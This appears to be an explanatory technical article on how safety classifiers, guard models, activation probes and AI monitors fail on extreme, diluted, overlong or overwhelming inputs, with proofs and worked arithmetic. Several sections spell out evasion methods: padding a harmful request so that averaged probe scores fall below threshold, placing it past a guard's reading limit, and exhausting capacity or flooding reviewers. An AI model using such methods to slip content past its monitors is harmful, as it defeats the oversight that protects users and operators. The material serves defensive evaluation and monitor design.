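# How AI classifiers and monitors fail on extreme, overlong and overwhelming inputs

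## What detectors do and four ways an input can be too much for them

An AI detector is a learned system that gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Online services run detectors over emails, uploaded files and chatbot requests to find spam, malware or attempts to get help with a weapon. Makers of cars and robots use them to flag scenes unlike anything in the training data. A monitor is a detector that watches another AI system's inputs, outputs or internal state while that system runs.

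Detectors learn from examples, and their developers mostly test them on similar inputs. Inputs in actual use can be far stranger, longer or more numerous. At some point a detector saturates, meaning that more input no longer usefully changes its response, because its score, sensor, context, computing time or human reviewers are at their limit.

### From input to score to decision

Most current detectors are neural networks. The network computes a raw number, called a logit, for each label it can give. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the logits are 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the powers are about 20.1 and 2.7, and "unsafe" receives 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. The largest of these numbers is called the softmax confidence, but Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warn in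 *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that, taken alone, it is a poor guide to how likely the network is to be right.

With two labels, the confidence depends only on the difference between the logits. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) calls the unsafe logit minus the safe logit the margin. For a margin *m*, the confidence in "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of zero gives exactly 0.5. In the simplest form of saturation, the confidence barely changes once the margin is large. Raising the margin from 2 to 4 lifts the confidence from 0.88 to 0.98, but raising it from 10 to 12 changes only the fifth decimal place.

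The threshold then turns the score into a decision. Developers of guard models often fix it at 0.5, a habit that *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) criticises as often suboptimal. Where the threshold ought to lie depends on how many errors of each sort the operator can bear, and a table of counts makes these errors visible. Suppose that a detector reads 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
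|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the detector catches, here 80 percent. The false negative rate is the share that it misses, here 20 percent, so the two always add up to 100 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that raise an alarm, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2 percent. Even at that low rate, only 80 of the 278 alarms concern a harmful message, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, can be misleading when harmful messages are this rare. The detector in the table has an accuracy of 97.8 percent, but a detector that never raised an alarm would reach 99 percent without catching any harmful messages.

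Lowering the threshold raises recall and the false positive rate together. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, counting ties as half. For example, if three harmful inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful input scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

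The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce more false alarms than anyone could handle, but an operator deploys a score, a rule for combining scores and only one threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) centres its argument on this gap.

### Guard models, activation probes and OOD detectors

A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to label text as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced the usual design, which puts the list of hazard categories in the prompt so that an operator can replace it. ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian and WildGuard use the same design with different base models. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026), current guards have between 1 and 9 billion parameters and need a GPU to answer at a usable speed. This hardware requirement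 matters once inputs become long or numerous.

The way to get a score from a guard model depends on its output format. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a model whose first output token (a word or piece of a word) is either "safe" or "unsafe". The system compares the probability of "unsafe" with an adjustable threshold. Other guard models write out a formatted verdict, so comparing their first token's probability with a threshold would not be meaningful.

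Activation probes don't need a second language model. While a model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses the activations from a layer in the middle of the model. The simplest probe uses a learned set of weights to turn each token's activations into one number, then averages these numbers over the whole text. It then adds a constant and applies a squashing function to get a score between 0 and 1, which is compared with the threshold. Because the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the operator's bill, whereas using a comparably capable language model as the monitor could double it. The operator can also combine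 the two in a cascade, trusting the probe when its score is very high or very low and sending the uncertain cases to a language model.

The third detector measures how familiar an input is, rather than how harmful. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source than the training data, as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives a photograph of a street. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed what became the standard baseline, which treats low softmax confidence from the ordinary classifier as a sign of unfamiliarity. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) lists many later detectors that use other scores. Some measure the distance from the input to the nearest class of training examples, and others measure how badly a network trained on normal data reconstructs the input. Novelty detection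 and anomaly detection share these methods but set the task differently. Novelty detection treats all the training data as one normal class, while in anomaly detection the training data may already contain some abnormal cases. An OOD detector usually works alongside a classifier that must still sort familiar inputs into several classes.

### Four kinds of overload

An input has extreme magnitude when it lies far from the training data. A digit classifier might receive an array of numbers a thousand times larger than any pixel value in its training images, and it would still return one of the ten digits, because its softmax outputs always sum to one across those digits, with no share for "none of these". Low confidence may not reveal such an input either, because in a common family of networks confidence tends to grow as the input moves away from the training data.

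Dilution is the weakening of a detector's response as the harmful share of an input shrinks. Someone might place a 200-word request for malware inside 32,000 words of encyclopaedia articles, making the harmful share about 0.6 percent. A probe that averages over tokens would then be averaging mostly harmless text. Guard models also lose recall in long text. Chen and colleagues distinguish dilution from the effect of length itself. A 32,000-word text in which every passage is harmful is not diluted, but its length may still cause problems, for instance by exceeding the context window, the most text a language model can take in at once.

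An input can exceed a detector's capacity by saturating its sensor, using up its time budget or overfilling its context window. A sender could submit documents so large that a guard model processing them misses the deadline for checking other users' messages. Such deadlines are tight because the guard runs on every request and every response. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90 percent of its guard calls, and its serving design keeps oversized inputs from using the capacity that other traffic needs. A bright enough light can drive a camera's pixels to their maximum, and text that runs past the end of a context window may never reach the detector. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) classifies deliberate attempts to exhaust capacity as energy-latency attacks and notes that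 they require only the ability to send queries.

A detector can produce more alarms than people can review. If a team can read 300 alarms a day but receives 3,000, it may miss the one that concerns a real intrusion, even though the detector may be working as its developers measured. In the table above, 10,000 messages produced 278 alarms, which such a team could handle, but a million messages with the same error rates and the same mix would produce 27,800. Gao adds that the burden falls on whole tasks, and an AI agent's task can include many separate checks, each with its own chance of a false alarm. An attacker can also deliberately cause more false alarms by sending harmless messages that look harmful.

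Reducing one kind of overload can cause another. For example, cutting a long document into short pieces makes any harmful text a larger share of the piece it appears in, but it also requires more checks, which take more computing time and create more chances for false alarms.

### How overload differs from the classic adversarial example

Most research on attacks against classifiers has dealt with small changes to ordinary inputs. In the classic adversarial example, an attacker starts from a natural input *x* and produces a near-copy *x′* that the classifier gets wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) expresses the closeness condition as D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of distance and ε a small budget. For images, a common choice of D lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than ε. The change is kept small so that the true label stays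 the same. A picture of a cat with imperceptible noise is still a picture of a cat, so a changed decision must be an error.

Overload doesn't require a small change to the input. A 32,000-word document is obviously different from the 200-word request inside it, but only the harmful content has to survive. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, where the altered program may look quite different as long as it still does its damage. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) offers a finer scale of what attackers may do. At the strict end, they receive an input and may change it only in ways that preserve its content. With a content-constrained input, they may build anything that carries a certain payload, which includes dilution. At the loose end, they may submit anything at all, including meaningless arrays of huge numbers and documents meant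 only to keep a server busy.

Spammers were already using dilution in the early 2000s, when they padded their emails with innocent "good words" to get past simple filters. This was about a decade before researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool deep networks.

Average performance is a poor guide to how a detector handles either the small change or the overload, because testers draw inputs at random and an attacker chooses them. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of finding the failure, yet someone who looks for it on purpose may find it quickly. Overload can also happen without an attacker, as when low sun blinds a camera or an honest user uploads a very long contract.

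### What an attacker knows and may change

A claim that a detector is robust means little without a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and model architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most send queries and see the answers. A grey-box attacker falls in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters.

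Black-box attacks are the most practical, but Carlini and colleagues recommend designing against white-box attackers. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random choices the detector makes afresh for each input can meet these conditions, but a fixed threshold hardly does because an attacker can find it by trial and error.

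An attacker's capabilities can be described as a budget. For the classic adversarial example, the budget is ε, the limit on how much the input can be changed. For overload, it is more natural to count words of padding, requests per minute, or the number of false alarms an attacker can set off before someone blocks the account. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) would add computing effort to any such description, so that readers can tell attacks that need little computation from those that need a lot.

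In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence. If a guard model reads only the first 4,000 words of each document, the attacker puts the request at word 4,001. An older attack, designed without knowledge of the limit, might put the request at the top and fail, which would make the defence look sound. Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were tuned against other defences.

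### Failing open and failing closed

A detector will eventually fail to give a usable answer. A system that then lets the input through fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps confidential data out of the prompts programmers send to coding assistants, fails closed. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than a set time (ten seconds by default), returns a malformed answer or cannot be reached. The reasoning is that a leak is irreversible, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences the programmer.

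Anyone who can exhaust the detector can stop the service for everybody if the system fails closed, or get inputs past the detector if it fails open. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) bases the response on risk. When a safety check exceeds its time limit, high-risk actions stop, and lower-risk actions may proceed if the system logs them and escalates the case. Blocking every command to a robot could leave it pressing on someone's arm, so *AuthGuard-R* (2026) rejects ordinary actions when its check fails but proposes keeping a short list of emergency actions available, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force or calling a person.

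The same choice arises with alarm volume, where an action can either wait until a reviewer has read the alarm or go ahead in the meantime. Extreme magnitude and dilution usually trigger neither fallback. Software can detect a timeout or a malformed answer, but a detector that misses a harmful paragraph in a long document still returns a well-formed "safe" on time.

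## Proofs about extreme inputs: why confidence grows far from the training data

The confidence of ReLU networks, which include many image classifiers, tends to grow far from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the softmax confidence arbitrarily close to 1. They also argued that no adjustment to the network's outputs can fix this.

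### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function max(0, *t*), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each hidden layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies the ReLU. The last layer skips the ReLU and outputs the logits.

Multiplying by a matrix and adding constants is an affine operation, the many-dimensional version of a straight line. Only the ReLU bends the line, at the point where its input is zero. For example, suppose a network takes one number *x* and returns 0.5*x* + 2·max(0, *x* − 1). Below *x* = 1, the ReLU outputs zero, so the network returns 0.5*x*. Above *x* = 1, the network returns 2.5*x* − 2. The function has two straight pieces that meet at *x* = 1.

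Larger networks work the same way. For a given input, each hidden unit is either on or off, so its ReLU multiplies by 1 or 0. The layers then combine into a single affine function, f(*x*) = V*x* + c, where the matrix V has one row for each class and c has one constant for each class. This formula holds until some unit switches. Inputs that share an on-off pattern form a region with flat sides, called a polytope. Each polytope is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it may be enormous. Some regions extend to infinity.

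Convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling preserve this structure. So does the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

### Following a ray outwards

Multiplying an input *x*, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, by a growing scale *a* gives points *ax* along a ray. The ray starts at the origin, where every value is zero, and passes through *x*.

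The ray must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. If it left a region and came back, that region would contain two points of the ray but not all of the stretch between them, which is impossible for a convex region. The ray therefore visits each region at most once, and there are only finitely many regions.

In the final region, the logit of class *k* is *a*(v_k·*x*) + c_k, where v_k is the row of V for that class. The gap between classes *k* and *l* is

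*a*(v_k − v_l)·*x* + (c_k − c_l).

The constants stay the same while the first term grows in proportion to *a*. If *k* is the class with the largest v_k·*x*, its lead over every other class grows without limit. Its softmax confidence is 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes). Each exponential shrinks towards zero, so the confidence tends to 1. Hein and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.1, showing that for almost any *x* and any ε > 0, some scale *a* gives one class a confidence of at least 1 − ε.

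The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region. If two classes shared the winning row, the gap between their scores would stay at c_k − c_l however large the input became. Hein and colleagues find such sharing hardly imaginable in a normally trained network and know of no way to enforce it during training. The word "almost" in the theorem excludes rays on which two different rows tie exactly, and an input drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of lying on one.

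Suppose a classifier has two classes, whose logits are 0.5*a* − 2 and 0.3*a* − 1 for *a* ≥ 1. The gap, the first logit minus the second, is 0.2*a* − 1. At *a* = 1 the gap is −0.8, which gives the first class a confidence of 0.31. At *a* = 10 the gap is 1 and the confidence is 0.73, and at *a* = 40 the gap is 7 and the confidence is 0.999.

In this example, the larger of the two confidences starts at 0.69 for the second class, falls to 0.5 at *a* = 5, where the classes tie, and then climbs for the first class. A moderately enlarged input may therefore look suspicious because confidence is low, while a greatly enlarged one is classified with near certainty. The theorem doesn't determine which class this will be, so a detector can assign "safe" as much confidence as "unsafe".

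The theorem also applies when only part of the input grows. Hoffmann and Klein (2026), in *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, treat the features that stay fixed as part of the first layer's constants and apply the theorem to the rest. Their model predicts the stage of the disease from a brain scan and a date. If a patient's records end in 2008 and the new scan is from 2025, the scan may look ordinary, but the date is 17 years beyond the patient's history. An ordinary network may then put nearly all its probability on one stage. The condition on identical rows has to hold for the growing features alone, though Hoffmann and Klein don't state this in their corollary. If two stages have equal weights on time and differ only in their weights on the scan, a later date never widens the gap between their scores.

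### Why adjusting the confidence does not help

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax. Developers usually choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on ordinary data. In the example, the gap becomes (0.2*a* − 1)/T, which still grows without limit as *a* increases. With T = 10, confidence reaches 0.999 at a scale of about 350 instead of about 40.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, measured the effect on a classifier for two easily confused classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. They gave it 2,000 images of random noise multiplied by 100. Its average confidence on the noise was 98.9 percent without temperature scaling and 97.6 percent with it. The AUROC for telling real images from noise was 0.113 both times, so the classifier was usually more confident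 about the noise than about the real images. Temperature scaling did not change the AUROC because, with two classes, it preserves the order of the confidences, and the AUROC depends only on that order.

A reject option lets a classifier decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Far from the training data the confidence is high, so the classifier answers. With a threshold of 0.99, it accepts the example input at scales above about 28. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 only raises that scale to about 51, and would also reject more of the ordinary inputs that the classifier gets right.

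### Networks whose confidence falls with distance

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks. An RBF network computes each logit as a weighted sum of the terms e^(−γ‖*x* − *x_l*‖²), where *x* is the input, the *x_l* are stored training points, and γ sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Far from every stored point, all these terms are close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the network assigns every class nearly equal confidence.

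Theorem 3.2 gives the distance at which this happens. Let K be the number of classes and *r* the distance from the input to the nearest training point. To get S, add up the absolute differences between two classes' weights over all training points, and take the largest total for any pair of classes. If

*r*² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(S / ln(1 + Kε)),

then every class has a confidence within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1, S = 100 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.64 is enough to keep every confidence between 0.09 and 0.11. Hein and colleagues called it a very important open problem to find a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee.

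One approach keeps the ReLU network but treats its weights as uncertain. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages its predictions over that distribution. Kristiadi and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. For two classes, they approximate the averaged prediction by replacing the logit gap *m* with

*z* = *m* / √(1 + (π/8)·s²),

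where s² is the variance of the gap under the uncertain weights. Along a ray, *m* grows in proportion to the scale. The variance grows with the square of the scale, so its square root keeps pace with *m*, and *z* levels off. The table applies this to the earlier example, assuming a standard deviation s of 0.3*a*.

| Scale *a* | Ordinary confidence in the first class | With temperature 10 | With Gaussian weights |
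|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 | 0.74 |

The last column never exceeds 0.75. A larger variance would bring the limit closer to 0.5, but it would also lower confidence on ordinary inputs. The approximation does not move the decision boundary. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough.

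Their proof covers only two classes, and it guarantees a confidence limit below 1, which may still be high. In the two-class CIFAR-10 test, adding uncertainty to the last layer lowered average confidence on the scaled noise to 50.6 percent. They also tested classifiers with more classes on noise multiplied by 2,000. Average confidence fell from 98.7 to 17.4 percent on the full CIFAR-10 task, but stayed at 99.9 percent on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adding uncertainty to every layer, which takes more computation, reduced the MNIST figure to 55.6 percent. Hoffmann and Klein also use a Bayesian last layer and report much better long-term predictions, although their two long-term test sets contain only 92 and 11 observations.

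Later in 2020, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig) addressed the remaining confidence by adding infinitely many ReLU features to a Bayesian network. Developers can add them to a trained network with little extra computation. The variance then grows with the cube of the distance from the data, so the denominator of *z* outgrows the numerator and *z* tends to zero. As a result, the network becomes as uncertain as it can be far from the data.

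Another approach lowers the classifier's confidence on inputs that seem unfamiliar. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, fit one probability density to the training data and another to a broad collection of unrelated images. The final confidence is a weighted average of the network's softmax output and the uniform value 1/M, where M is the number of classes. The weights depend on how probable the input is under each density. Suppose the unrelated-image density is 99 times as high as the training-data density, and the prior odds are equal. If a ten-class network's softmax confidence is 1, the final confidence is 0.01 + 0.99/10, or about 0.11.

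Both densities are mixtures of Gaussians, and every Gaussian for unrelated images must be wider than every Gaussian for the training data. A wider Gaussian falls off more slowly, so the unrelated-image density always dominates far from the data. Meinke and Hein give an explicit distance beyond which confidence in every class is at most (1 + ε)/M. They also prove an upper limit on confidence throughout a ball around any chosen point, which testing individual points cannot provide. The adjustment never changes which class ranks first.

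Adding a class for unfamiliar inputs can also work, but its logit has to grow faster than the others. If the extra class is another row of V, it isn't guaranteed to have the largest logit on a given ray. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) compute the extra logit from the squares of the network's last hidden features, with positive weights (*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*). The ordinary logits grow in proportion to the scale and the extra logit grows with the square of the scale, so the extra class eventually has the largest logit on almost every ray.

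They tested this on noise multiplied by 10,000, with thresholds that accepted 95 percent of ordinary images. Standard classifiers accepted between 99.4 and 100 percent of the noise as familiar, depending on the dataset and the kind of noise, while networks with the squared class accepted none. Another density-based detector, which fits Gaussians to a network's internal features, also accepted none of the noise. But on more realistic tests, made up mostly of other image collections, it accepted 38 percent of the unfamiliar images after training on CIFAR-10, compared with 6 percent for the squared class. A detector can therefore reject all the extreme noise it is tested on and still accept many unfamiliar inputs closer to the training data.

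### Bounded inputs and the scaling test

The proof of Theorem 3.1 works only if inputs can grow without limit, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Features such as dates or amounts of money may have no natural upper limit. But pixel values in a digital image lie in a fixed range, usually written as 0 to 1, and software can enforce that range by clipping, which replaces any value above 1 with 1.

To test this in practice, Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest scale at which an ordinary classifier reached 99.9 percent confidence. They ran this search 10,000 times for each classifier, then clipped the scaled images back to the valid pixel range and counted how many still received more than 95 percent confidence.

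| Training images | Median scale for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Clipping made the images valid again but hardly reduced the overconfidence, even though the theorem does not cover clipped images. At a scale of 8.1, clipping sets every pixel value that started above about 0.12 to the maximum. In uniform noise, that is roughly 88 percent of the values, so the clipped image is mostly white with scattered darker or coloured dots. Training the networks to have low confidence on noise raised the median scale for CIFAR-10 to 45.3, but scaling up the input still eventually produced 99.9 percent confidence.

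These figures describe small convolutional networks from 2018, so they do not show how often a current system would fail. However, *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) reports that standard image classifiers still give a long tail of overconfident predictions on clearly unfamiliar inputs.

### How normalisation changes the argument in transformers

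Guard models and other large language models are transformers, which, unlike the networks in the theorem, normalise their internal vectors. Layer normalisation takes a vector of *d* numbers, subtracts their average, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. The division removes almost all information about the vector's overall size, so multiplying a long vector by 40 leaves the result nearly unchanged.

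Rashid and colleagues conclude that layer normalisation prevents confidence from coming arbitrarily close to 1, because the logits computed after it stay bounded. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, does not bound the logits, because it rescales by statistics from the training set and so leaves extremely large inputs extremely large.

However, the position of the normalisation matters. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, point out that a transformer block adds its output to its input. A very large vector can therefore stay very large after this addition, even if the block normalises its input before processing it. A final normalisation, applied just before the model computes its prediction, does bound the output. For any input, the length of the normalised vector is at most the largest learned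 scale times √*d*, plus the length of the offset vector.

A language model receives text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a stored vector for each one. A sender can make the text longer or stranger but can't multiply a token's vector by 40. The starting vectors are therefore bounded, and each block adds only a bounded amount. This means an activation probe on a middle layer receives bounded vectors, even though it reads them before the final normalisation. However, this argument gives no useful limit on how large those vectors, or the probe's score, may become.

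*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves a bound that accounts for training. It applies to infinitely wide, fully connected networks, an idealisation that makes the outcome of training mathematically tractable. Without layer normalisation, some training sets produce networks whose average output over random starting weights grows without limit. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps this average bounded for every training set. The bound depends on training, because other networks with layer normalisation can fit the same data equally well and still have arbitrarily large outputs. In small experiments with ordinary finite networks that predicted quantities rather than classes, the outputs of unnormalised networks continued in a straight line outside the training range, while those of normalised networks quickly levelled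 off.

A classifier with bounded logits can still be very confident. Suppose the final vector has 768 entries, the learned scales are all 1, the offsets are 0, and the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1. The logit gap can then be as large as √768, or about 27.7, which corresponds to a confidence within a trillionth of 1. Classifiers produce very high confidences even on ordinary inputs. In *ADS-C* (2026), a study of defences against copying a model through its outputs, half of the CIFAR-10 evaluation images received confidences above 0.99999. A bound that allows such high confidences also allows them when the classifier is wrong.

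Normalisation can nevertheless lower confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examined neurons in GPT-2, an older family of language models, that write large vectors with almost no direct effect on which next token ranks first. These vectors make the final normalisation shrink everything else, which flattens the output probabilities. Removing the same neurons from versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation had almost no effect. The study concerned ordinary next-token prediction, so it does not show whether these neurons respond to unfamiliar inputs.

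Fewer experiments have tested transformers on enlarged inputs. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (2024) tests detectors on hospital records with one variable multiplied by a constant. It cites earlier experiments in which transformers for tabular data showed little of the overconfidence seen in ReLU networks.

Stable outputs may still be wrong. Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to infer polynomials with coefficients between −1 and 1 from example points. For straight lines, the mean squared error was about 0.000009 within that range. When they drew the coefficients from a range ten times as wide, the error rose to 27, although ordinary least squares still solved the task exactly. As the inputs or target values grew, the predictions stopped at fixed upper and lower values regardless of the correct answer. A model trained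 without the final normalisation did not have this limit, but its error still rose sharply. If a detector's score levelled off in the same way, it would stay at one value however extreme the input became, and that value could be above or below the alarm threshold.

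## The arithmetic of long inputs: averages, maxima and false alarms

A sender who can't make any single token extreme can still send more tokens. Most detectors for long text score each token or segment, then pool the scores, meaning they combine them into one number or verdict. The pooling rule largely determines how a detector fails on a long input. Detectors that average the scores tend to miss harmful passages surrounded by harmless text, while those that take the maximum tend to raise false alarms.

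### Averages

Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of +5 and each harmless token −1, and raises an alarm when the mean is above zero. If a prompt has *n* tokens, 50 of them harmful, the mean is

(50·5 − (*n* − 50)·1)/*n* = 300/*n* − 1.

The mean is 2.0 at 100 tokens and −0.97 at 10,000. It reaches zero at 300 tokens, so 250 harmless tokens, or a few paragraphs, are enough to hide the request. Some of the probes tested by Kramár and colleagues run a small neural network on each token before averaging. This changes the individual scores, but added harmless tokens still lower the mean.

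A threshold of −0.98 would catch the 10,000-token prompt, but the averages of harmless prompts vary too. If the scores of harmless tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 2, the mean over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.02. The 50 harmful tokens raise the mean by 0.03, or 1.5 standard deviations. In a prompt of a million tokens, they raise it by only 0.15 standard deviations. As the prompt length *n* grows, the harmful tokens' effect shrinks as 1/*n* but the random variation shrinks only as 1/√*n*, so even a threshold adjusted for length separates harmful from harmless prompts less reliably.

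### Attention weights

Attention pooling replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. Each token gets a relevance logit, and a softmax turns these logits into weights. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a softmax probe, which uses the token scores as these logits, from an attention probe, which learns to compute them separately.

If one token's logit is 6 higher than that of each of the other *n* − 1 tokens, its weight is

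e^6/(e^6 + *n* − 1).

Since e^6 is about 403, the token counts as much as 403 ordinary ones. It receives 29 percent of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 0.4 percent among 100,000. In the example above, harmful and harmless scores differ by 6, so a softmax probe would give each harmful token about 403 times the weight of a harmless one. The pooled score would then stay above zero until the input reached about 101,000 tokens, instead of 300. The sender could still hide the request, but would need about 403 times as much padding.

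Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that the same limit applies to attention inside language models. If the logits stay within a range of width δ and the softmax has temperature θ, no token's weight can exceed e^(δ/θ)/*n*. They also show that in a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary, the logits stay within a fixed range however long the text is. When they fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models, δ averaged 5.69 and 5.82 across the models' attention heads, each of which computes one set of weights. The largest δ was 32.7, at which the limit would have no effect for any realistic length.

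Halving the temperature doubles the advantage from 6 to 12 and raises the token's weight among 100,000 from 0.4 to 62 percent. Among ten million tokens, the weight is only 1.6 percent. A lower temperature also gives more weight to whichever token has the largest logit, even if it is the wrong one. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 percent on sets of 16 and 12.4 percent on sets of 16,384. Adjusting the temperature to the spread of the weights raised accuracy on the larger sets only to 14.0 percent. Larger sets contain more close competitors, so the wrong item is more likely to have the largest logit.

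Chen and colleagues measured attention in six guard models as texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of attention on the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its original value, a much smaller change than the 128-fold growth in length. The top 5 percent of attention heads carried between 28 and 52 percent of this attention. One remedy they propose lowers the softmax temperature only in heads that consistently single out harmful text.

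### Maxima and the OR rule

If one token scores +5, padding can't bring the maximum below +5 unless it changes that token's own score. An alarm on the maximum is an OR rule, which flags the whole input if any token or segment exceeds the threshold. Chunked detection runs a guard model on each segment and combines the verdicts this way. Chen and colleagues found that it improves recall on long texts.

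Each harmless segment, however, is another chance for a false alarm. If *m* segments each have an independent probability *p* of a false alarm, the probability for the whole input is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If each of 1,000 segments has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm, the whole input has a 63 percent chance of at least one. Keeping this to 1 percent requires lowering the chance per segment to about 0.001 percent. At the same rate per segment, smaller segments make a false alarm more likely because there are more of them. Chen and colleagues tried segments of 64 to 512 words. A 32,768-word text contains 512 of the smallest segments or 64 of the largest, so at 0.1 percent per segment, the chance of a false alarm would be 40 percent or 6 percent, respectively.

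A stricter threshold lowers recall. If the scores of harmless segments follow a bell curve, a 0.1 percent false positive rate requires a threshold 3.1 standard deviations above their average, and a 0.001 percent rate requires 4.3. If the scores of harmful segments follow the same curve shifted up by 4 standard deviations, recall on a single harmful segment falls from 82 to 40 percent. The stricter rate is also hard to verify. Even with no false alarms, a tester needs about 300,000 independent harmless segments to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.001 percent.

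Segments of the same document share an author and a topic, so their false alarms are usually correlated. If all 1,000 segments raised alarms together, the whole input would have only a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. As a less extreme case, suppose that 1 percent of documents are security manuals, whose segments each have a 10 percent chance of a false alarm, and that no other document ever causes one. The average is still 0.1 percent per segment, but only about 1 percent of documents raise a false alarm, compared with 63 percent if the errors were independent. But nearly every long security manual raises one, so the same users are affected each time.

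The chance of a false alarm on a whole input cannot exceed the sum of the chances for its segments, however correlated the segments' false alarms are. If each of a thousand segments has a 0.001 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole input is therefore at most 1 percent. That per-segment limit may be stricter than necessary, and an operator can find a looser one by measuring false alarms on whole harmless documents of realistic length.

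Correlation also affects recall. If an attacker's request appears in ten segments and the detector has an independent 50 percent chance of catching each one, it catches at least one 99.9 percent of the time. If the segments use the same wording and the detector tends to catch or miss them all together, the chance of catching any may stay near 50 percent.

### Harm spread across segments

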